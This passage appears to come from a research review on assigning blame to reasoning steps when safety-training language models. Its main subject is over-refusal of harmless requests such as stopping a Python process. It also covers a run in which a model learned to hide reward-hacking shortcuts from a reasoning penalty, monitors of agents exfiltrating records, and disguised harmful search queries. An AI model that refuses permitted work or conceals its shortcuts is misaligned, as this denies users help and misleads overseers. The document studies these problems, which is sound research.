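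Avoiding the sentence could also weaken the model's reasoning. The search favours steps that don't mention danger when the user asks how to blow up a balloon, and steps that do when the user asks how to blow up a house. A model that learned both preferences would have to tell the two requests apart before writing the sentence in which it might have compared them. It might do this well, but it would do it without written reasoning, and the synonym experiment suggests that a decision made that way can depend heavily on a single word.

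Training on sibling steps that follow the sentence can teach the model the better lesson of answering once the risk has been dismissed. If each next step determines whether the model answers or refuses, four samples will include both an answer and a refusal about 84 percent of the time. However, UCB1 sends fewer rollouts to branches with lower averages, so the search will tend to collect fewer of these pairs than if it explored both branches equally.

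Kim and Kim provide the closest experimental evidence that a model can learn the wrong lesson from correct labels, although they trained models on finished responses rather than rollout scores. All 256 of their safety examples responded to harmful requests, so every refusal was justified. They chose a word, such as "kill" or "shoot", and added a stock refusal sentence only to the roughly 51 responses whose requests contained it. The other responses just explained the problem with the request.

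They did this for five words. Each time, the model complied less often with harmless questions containing the chosen word than a model trained on explanations alone did. The drop ranged from 6 percentage points for "kill" to 24 for "money". The result for "money" overstates the effect, because compliance with those questions fell by 18 points even when the researchers chose a different word. Each word had only 50 test questions, so the drop for "kill" is a difference of three questions. Still, the chosen word had the lowest compliance rate in all five cases.

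Adding a stock phrase to the safety data can make a model refuse more harmless prompts even if the phrase doesn't mention refusing. When Kim and Kim began every explanation in the safety data with "Thank you for asking!", compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 71 to 44 percent. Any phrase that appears only in the safety examples may make it easier for the model to treat those requests as a separate type, which it can then learn to recognize by their vocabulary. Compliance was 80 percent with explanations that named the requested action and 66 percent with general ones. For step scores, these results suggest checking whether the preferred steps share a stock phrase, even a friendly one.

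### Varying wording and inference separately

To find out which of these things is happening, researchers could vary the wording and the inference independently within the same step. Suppose the user asks how to stop a frozen Python process. This request avoids the word "kill", so the word can appear in the reasoning alone. The step then comes in four versions:

| | Sound inference | Faulty inference |
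|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | The user wants to stop a process, which is a running program. | The user wants to stop a process, which must belong to someone else. |
| Alarming wording | The user wants to kill a process, which is a running program. | The user wants to kill a process, which must belong to someone else. |

Nothing in the request supports the claim that the process belongs to someone else. For each version, the researchers would run rollouts, record the PRM's score, and ask reviewers whether the step is justified. The reviewers shouldn't see how the rollouts ended. Someone should also count refusals by reading the final answers, so the count doesn't depend on the automatic grader.

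Each way for wording to matter predicts a different pattern when "kill" replaces "stop":

| What the wording affects | Refusals counted by people | Average rollout reward | PRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model writes next | Rise | Falls | Falls if the PRM predicts the reward well |
| Only the PRM, through a learned correlation | No change | No change | Falls |
| Only the grader, through the style of the final answer | No change | Changes | Changes if the PRM learned from that grader |

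Reviewers should give both wordings the same rating in every case and lower the rating only for the faulty inference. More than one pattern could be present, so the sizes of the effects also matter.

Suppose that when the inference is sound, the model refuses after 5 percent of steps with neutral wording and 15 percent of steps with an alarming word. When the inference is faulty, the rates are 40 percent with neutral wording and 70 percent with the alarming word. The alarming word adds 10 percentage points when the inference is sound and 30 when it is faulty, averaging 20. The faulty inference adds 35 points with neutral wording and 55 with the alarming word, averaging 45. The inference therefore has the larger effect, and the alarming word increases that effect, which an experiment that changed only the wording or only the inference would not show.

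With 100 rollouts after each version, the standard error of either average effect would be at most 5 percentage points. Testing 100 requests would take 40,000 rollouts and give a much more precise overall estimate.

None of the PRM or trigger-word studies above applied this design to reasoning steps. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) did something similar with whole prompts. It sorted existing ones by harmfulness and by alarming vocabulary, and found that harmfulness raised refusals more than the vocabulary did. The sorted groups still differ in many other ways, a problem that editing a single step would avoid.

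The edited steps shouldn't announce a decision. If the faulty version ended with "so I must refuse", the experiment would mostly measure whether the model follows an instruction it has just written. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found a related problem in studies that corrupt parts of a model's reasoning. In one comparison, corrupting the final statement of the answer had about seven times the effect of corrupting the middle steps. The paper warns that process reward models (PRMs) may likewise reward a step for agreeing with the stated answer, and recommends testing them on reasoning with and without such a statement.

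Handwritten steps could also make the effects look too small, as they did in the blackmail experiments by Macar and colleagues. Researchers could instead sample several hundred steps from the model at the same point and have reviewers sort them into the four groups. But if the model nearly always misreads the request, two of the groups would be almost empty.

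## Other ways to assign blame in safety reasoning

STAIR scores a step by the answers that follow it. A developer could instead have a judge read the step itself, mark the point where the reasoning first went wrong, or grade only the final answer.

*PRISM* objects directly to passing safety rewards back up a search tree. It trains models that handle both images and text, which can face requests whose parts are harmless separately but dangerous together. In one test question, the user supplies one picture of graffiti and another of an ancient Egyptian temple, and asks how to create the first on the second, which amounts to asking for help defacing a monument.

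The trained model reasons in four fixed stages:

- **Problem.** It reads the text and states what the user wants.
- **Caption.** It describes the images with the question in mind.
- **Reasoning.** It combines the two and looks for dangers that neither shows alone.
- **Output.** It answers or refuses.

The Problem stage classified the temple question as a creative request with no violation, which was a fair reading of the text. The Reasoning stage identified the damage to the temple, and the model refused.

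If the model had overlooked the damage and explained how to paint the temple, ordinary back-propagation would have passed the penalty to the Problem stage, even though that stage had read the text correctly. *PRISM* avoids this by giving each stage its own safety score, which isn't passed to other stages. GPT-4o rates each stage from 1 to 5, using a prompt written for that kind of stage. A Problem stage gets a 1 if it treats a safe question as unsafe or an unsafe question as safe. A refusal in the Output stage gets a 5 only if it names the right violation for the right reason.

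This judge can catch errors that STAIR's grader is never shown. If the model read the Python question as a request for violence, its Problem stage would get a 1 even if a later stage corrected the mistake. A correct refusal would also score lower with a bad reason than with a good one.

The search still passes helpfulness rewards back. GPT-4o rates each stage by comparing it with the same stage of a reference solution, and the rating also counts towards the earlier stages. The stated purpose is to refine the model's reasoning according to the quality of its responses, which makes sense when an early mistake causes later ones. In another example from the paper, a flowchart shows someone pressing a snooze button three times, for five minutes each, and the user asks how long it takes the person to get up. A caption that left out the three presses would make the right answer hard to reach, so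 it should share the blame for a wrong one.

For false refusals, the helpfulness reward may matter more than the safety scores. The paper illustrates the search with one harmful request, which gets safety scores, and one harmless request, which gets helpfulness scores. If the search always scores requests this way, it still back-propagates the penalty for refusing a harmless request. An accurate Problem stage could then lose credit because a later stage refused, the error *PRISM* was meant to prevent.

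### Testing the explanation

The main evidence for stage-by-stage safety scores is an ablation, an experiment that changes one part of a method at a time. The researchers trained the model Qwen2-VL in four ways. In the results below, attack success is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer, so lower is better.

| Training | Attack success, jailbreak test | Attack success, multi-image test | General ability (MM-Vet v2) |
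|---|---|---|---|
| Four-stage examples only | 13.2% | 30.1% | 38.5 |
| Plus simple step-level DPO | 7.8% | 6.9% | 33.0 |
| Plus tree search, safety rewards passed back | 5.1% | 11.0% | 43.1 |
| Plus tree search, safety rewards kept local | 0.38% | 6.0% | 48.9 |

Keeping the safety rewards local improved all three results. *PRISM* attributes this to better credit assignment, because accurate stages are no longer penalized for later failures.

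The judge could also account for the gain. When safety rewards pass back, a stage's score combines the judge's rating of that stage with its ratings of what came later. When they stay local, the score is the judge's rating of that stage alone, and the comparison shows that this gave better training labels. The combined score may have done worse because it assigned blame to accurate stages, as the researchers believe, or because using few rollouts added noise to a capable judge's ratings. More rollouts and a strict comparison of sibling steps might have removed much of the misplaced blame without any change to the judge, but the ablation doesn't include that version.

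The ablation also used only one base model, and nobody labeled which stage caused each failure. General ability scores are an imperfect guide to false refusals, since a model can score higher by reading images better while refusing just as often.

*PRISM* also compares its method with STAIR, using a version of STAIR rebuilt for images and training both systems on the same 1,000 examples. Attack success on the harder multi-image questions was 33.19 percent for STAIR and 13.00 percent for *PRISM*. But these questions require describing images, and only *PRISM* had a stage for that, so the scoring rule may explain only part of the difference.

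To check that the labels weren't specific to GPT-4o, the researchers had four judge models from three companies rank the same pairs. Any two judges agreed on 88.5 to 97.1 percent of the pairs. This is good evidence that the ratings are consistent, but weaker evidence that they are correct, because all the judges used the same human safety labels and reference answers. As with consensus filtering, agreement is stronger evidence when the judges use different information.

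Those labels could even bring back the problem that local scoring is meant to solve. The human label for the temple question would be "unsafe", and under the prompt for the Problem stage, the model is supposed to identify a violation in an unsafe question. A judge that follows the label could give the stage a low score even though the model correctly found nothing wrong with the text.

In another experiment, which comes closer to measuring causes, the researchers made the finished model skip particular stages and counted successful attacks on the harder multi-image questions. The attack success rate was 11.3 percent with every stage in place, 19.3 percent without the Problem stage, 14.5 percent without the Caption stage and 29.5 percent without either. Removing both stages raised the rate by 18.2 points, more than the 11.2-point sum of the separate increases. Each stage apparently makes up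 for part of the other's absence, so removing one at a time understates how much they matter, as it did for repeated ideas in the resampling experiments. A similar test on harmless requests, resampling the lowest-rated stage instead of skipping it, would show whether that stage produces the refusal.

### Marking the first risky step

*COMPASS* looks for the point where an agent's behaviour becomes dangerous. It trains search agents, which look up information over several rounds before they answer. Such an agent can split a harmful request into queries that each look harmless, then combine the results into an answer that the underlying model would have refused to write.

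Its tree search looks for paths that end in harm, which is the opposite of STAIR's aim. It decides where to search without rollouts, by having another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, estimate how well an action disguises the harmful aim and how close the agent is to achieving it. When a path reaches a final answer, an evaluator rates the harm, and the search uses that rating to label the risk of the earlier steps.

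If the answer is harmful enough, the method finds the earliest step whose risk passes a threshold. A model then reviews the situation and writes a safer alternative to that action, and the two actions become a pair for step-level DPO. The method also builds pairs from later risky actions and from the harmful answer itself, so it doesn't depend entirely on correctly identifying the earliest risky step.

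Across three tests, this training lowered the share of harmful answers from 52.1 to 18.0 percent for a Qwen agent and from 27.3 to 14.6 percent for a Llama agent. Both agents also answered more factual questions correctly. *COMPASS* did better on safety and usefulness than a version that learned only from final answers. But the usefulness tests consist of factual questions and, like STAIR's general tests, provide little evidence about false refusals.

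The rule for finding the first risky step uses the level of risk instead of the change in risk. On one set of disguised harmful requests, the Qwen agent gave harmful answers 86.8 percent of the time before this training. On a typical request from that set, nearly any first step would pass a threshold of, say, 50 percent, even if it had no effect on the outcome. Xiong and colleagues avoided this problem in mathematics by measuring the decline from the starting level.

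The procedure pairs the original action with a safer replacement but doesn't run the agent onward from the replacement, so it doesn't establish that the original action caused the outcome. Intervened preference optimization, a 2025 method, also replaces critical steps and trains on the change.

### The right moment to intervene

"Which step was responsible?" can have several correct answers, and Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *STEPSAFE*, label three of them. They train a monitor, a separate model that reviews each action an agent proposes and decides whether to let it continue, ask the user a question or stop it. For every harmful run in the training data, they record these points:

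- The **signal** is the first action that makes the risk visible.
- The **boundary** is the action that breaks the policy.
- The **last preventable step** is the last action at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm.

Suppose an agent has permission to read staff records for an internal report. It reads them, looks up a contact at another company, copies the records into a folder that outsiders can open, and emails the contact a link. The lookup is the signal, the copying is the boundary, and the email is the last preventable step. A monitor that stopped the agent when it read the records would have blocked legitimate work.

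The monitor's reward depends on where the agent is in this sequence:

| Point in the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the signal, or anywhere in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| From the signal up to the boundary | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| At the boundary, if the harm comes later | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between the boundary and the last preventable step | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| At the last preventable step | −1 | −1 | +1 |

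Training compares each decision with the others the monitor sampled at the same point. Suppose that just after the signal, five of eight samples say "continue", two say "ask" and one says "stop". An "ask" earns 1 while the other seven average −0.5, so its advantage is 1.5. A "continue" has an advantage of about −0.79. The calculation leaves out everything that happens later, so a later mistake can't lower the advantage of a correct early decision.

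Gu and colleagues compared this rule with three other ways of assigning credit, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter model each time. With one reward for the whole run, the monitor failed to intervene in time in 31.5 percent of harmful runs. With the new rule, which assigns credit more precisely, it failed in 26.4 percent. But the share of safe runs that it left alone also fell, from 73.4 to 70.1 percent, so it raised slightly more false alarms, which are its equivalent of false refusals.

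The researchers reduced the false alarms with a separate kind of feedback. When the monitor repeatedly stops safe actions for the same reason, it writes a rule explaining when such actions are harmless. The training program keeps the rule only if the rule clears at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the known violations it is tested on. In 327 pairs of runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run on the same task, this feedback raised the share of pairs the monitor judged correctly from 68.2 to 75.5 percent and lowered the share in which it flagged both runs from 23.2 to 16.5 percent.

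The training data also include 512 harmful runs, each paired with a harmless one. The two runs are identical up to the boundary, where one detail differs, such as a permission or a recipient. The monitor can tell them apart only by judging the action at the boundary. Developers could build similar pairs for false refusals, using chains of thought that are the same until the model misreads the request in one of them.

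All of this depends on the labels. One language model proposes the three points and a second checks them. The second model receives the proposed label and the run up to the step being labeled, but not the first model's reasoning or the original verdict. It can accept, revise or reject the label. Automatic checks then confirm that every quotation matches the record and that no label refers to future events.

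Gu and colleagues also tested the labels of the last preventable step. If those labels came too early, monitors that intervened in time would appear to have missed the harm. They compared how often each of 14 monitors flagged harmful runs at any point with how often it flagged them by the labelled step. The monitors ranked almost identically on the two rates, which differed by at most 2.3 percentage points for 12 of them.

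That result is evidence that the labels aren't much too early, but the test can't detect labels that are too late. The two rates would have matched perfectly even if the labelling model had chosen the last action of every run. The test also doesn't evaluate the signal or the boundary, which determine when the monitor should ask and when it should stop.

The three points could be adapted to false refusals. In the Python example, the signal would be the sentence where the model takes "kill" to mean violence, and the boundary would be its conclusion that policy forbids an answer. The last preventable step would be the last sentence after which the model still had a reasonable chance of helping. A reader can judge the first two, but finding the third requires rollouts.

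### Rewarding harmful thoughts

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* uses a method called SEAR to reward sentences that explore a harmful idea, even though they look like obvious candidates for blame. The theory is that a model must consider the dangerous reading of a request before it can tell whether that reading is right.

On a harmful request, SEAR rewards the reasoning and the answer separately. It scores both with the same moderation classifier, a program that estimates how harmful a text is. The reward for the reasoning increases with its harmfulness, up to a cap of 0.3, while the reward for the answer increases with its safety. In one example, the user asks for help with blackmail. The model plans how to obtain the victim's pictures and what to demand, notes that this is illegal, and refuses.

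The two rewards had to be kept separate. When the researchers added them together and applied the total to the whole response, the reasoning grew steadily more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. When they trained only on responses whose answers weren't yet fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful. With separate rewards, the reasoning became moderately harmful and the answers stayed safe.

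The paper's score combines resistance to two kinds of jailbreak with the share of harmless but alarming requests that the model answers. SEAR scored 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for its answers and 0.910 for one given the combined reward. All three started from the same model and used the same data, so the difference probably comes from the rewards.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from fewer false refusals, because the combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. A model that refused everything would resist every attack and answer no harmless request, yet it would score 0.71. The increase from 0.892 to 0.930 could therefore reflect better resistance to attacks, fewer false refusals or both.

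SEAR also divides the response into only two parts. The sentence that plans the blackmail and the sentence that recognizes it as illegal get the same reward, although only the second gives a reason to refuse. Because the classifier scores the text, a model might also earn the reward by using harmful language that doesn't clarify the request. The paper reports that the harmful reasoning stayed relevant to the prompts, which is evidence against the worst case, where the harmful language has nothing to do with the prompt.

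The method treats such thoughts in the opposite way to *COMPASS*, which would mark a step towards blackmail as risky and train the model to replace it. Part of the difference is that a search agent's query has effects outside the model, while a thought that users can't read may have none if the answer is safe.

*Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026) ranks whole responses and rewards a more conventional kind of safety reasoning. It places a safe answer with a marked block of safety analysis above one without, and gives extra credit for thorough analysis. This favours a visible format even when the shorter reasoning was sound. All 20,000 requests in this stage of training are jailbreaks, so the ranking never rewards a model for concluding that an alarming request is harmless.

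### Leaving the reasoning unscored

The main argument for not scoring the reasoning at all is that a model can get a higher reward by changing what it writes there without changing how it behaves. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in 2024, trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI hid that reasoning from the reward model, which graded only the answer. *PRISM* credits the method with stronger resistance to jailbreaks and fewer false refusals, so a developer may be able to reduce false refusals without judging individual steps.

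Google has since described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or getting a good grade without doing the task properly, accidentally covered the model's written thoughts (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes at length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

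Over the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that went unmentioned rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were roughly 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it discussed openly fell only from about 89 to 80, so the penalty mostly changed what the model disclosed.

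Google also examined a similar run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the start, which supports the view that the penalty caused the silence. But the run was small, wasn't part of any production model, and concerned cheating on tasks rather than decisions about safety.

The finding applies most directly to judges that read the reasoning. Suppose a judge gives a low score to any step that treats "kill" in the Python question as violence. The model could learn to write "The user has a question about Python" and then refuse anyway. The first step would no longer get a low score, but developers would lose the sentence that explained the refusal. *PRISM* would limit the damage by still giving the refusal a low score in the Output stage, but it wouldn't restore the explanation.

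STAIR's rollout scores give the model less reason to hide mistakes in its reasoning, because the grader sees only the request and the final answer, much like the reward model in deliberative alignment. A bland first step that usually leads to a refusal gets the same low value as an openly mistaken step that leads to refusals as often, so the model gains nothing by concealing the mistake. Step-level DPO can still remove an honest warning that tends to precede refusals, but only because of the answers that follow it, and refusing without the warning would score no better.

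Ordinary reinforcement learning on the final answer also doesn't reward the model for concealing its mistakes, but it brings back the original credit assignment problem of identifying which reasoning step caused the outcome.

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | What it judges | Who or what judges | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAIR | Final answers, averaged for each step | The model in training | Steps gain or lose credit because of later steps and grading mistakes |
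| *PRISM* | Each of four stages, with helpfulness also passed back | GPT-4o, using human labels and reference solutions | A stage can read well or badly without affecting the answer |
| *COMPASS* | An agent's actions from the first risky one onward | Language models | An action can pass the risk threshold without having raised the risk |
| Gu and colleagues | A monitor's decision about each action | One language model, checked by another | The labels can come too late, and they concern harm instead of refusals |
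| SEAR | The reasoning as a whole and the answer, separately | A moderation classifier on harmful requests | Every sentence of the reasoning gets the same reward |
| Deliberative alignment | The final answer | A reward model that can't see the reasoning | The reward doesn't identify the step that mattered |
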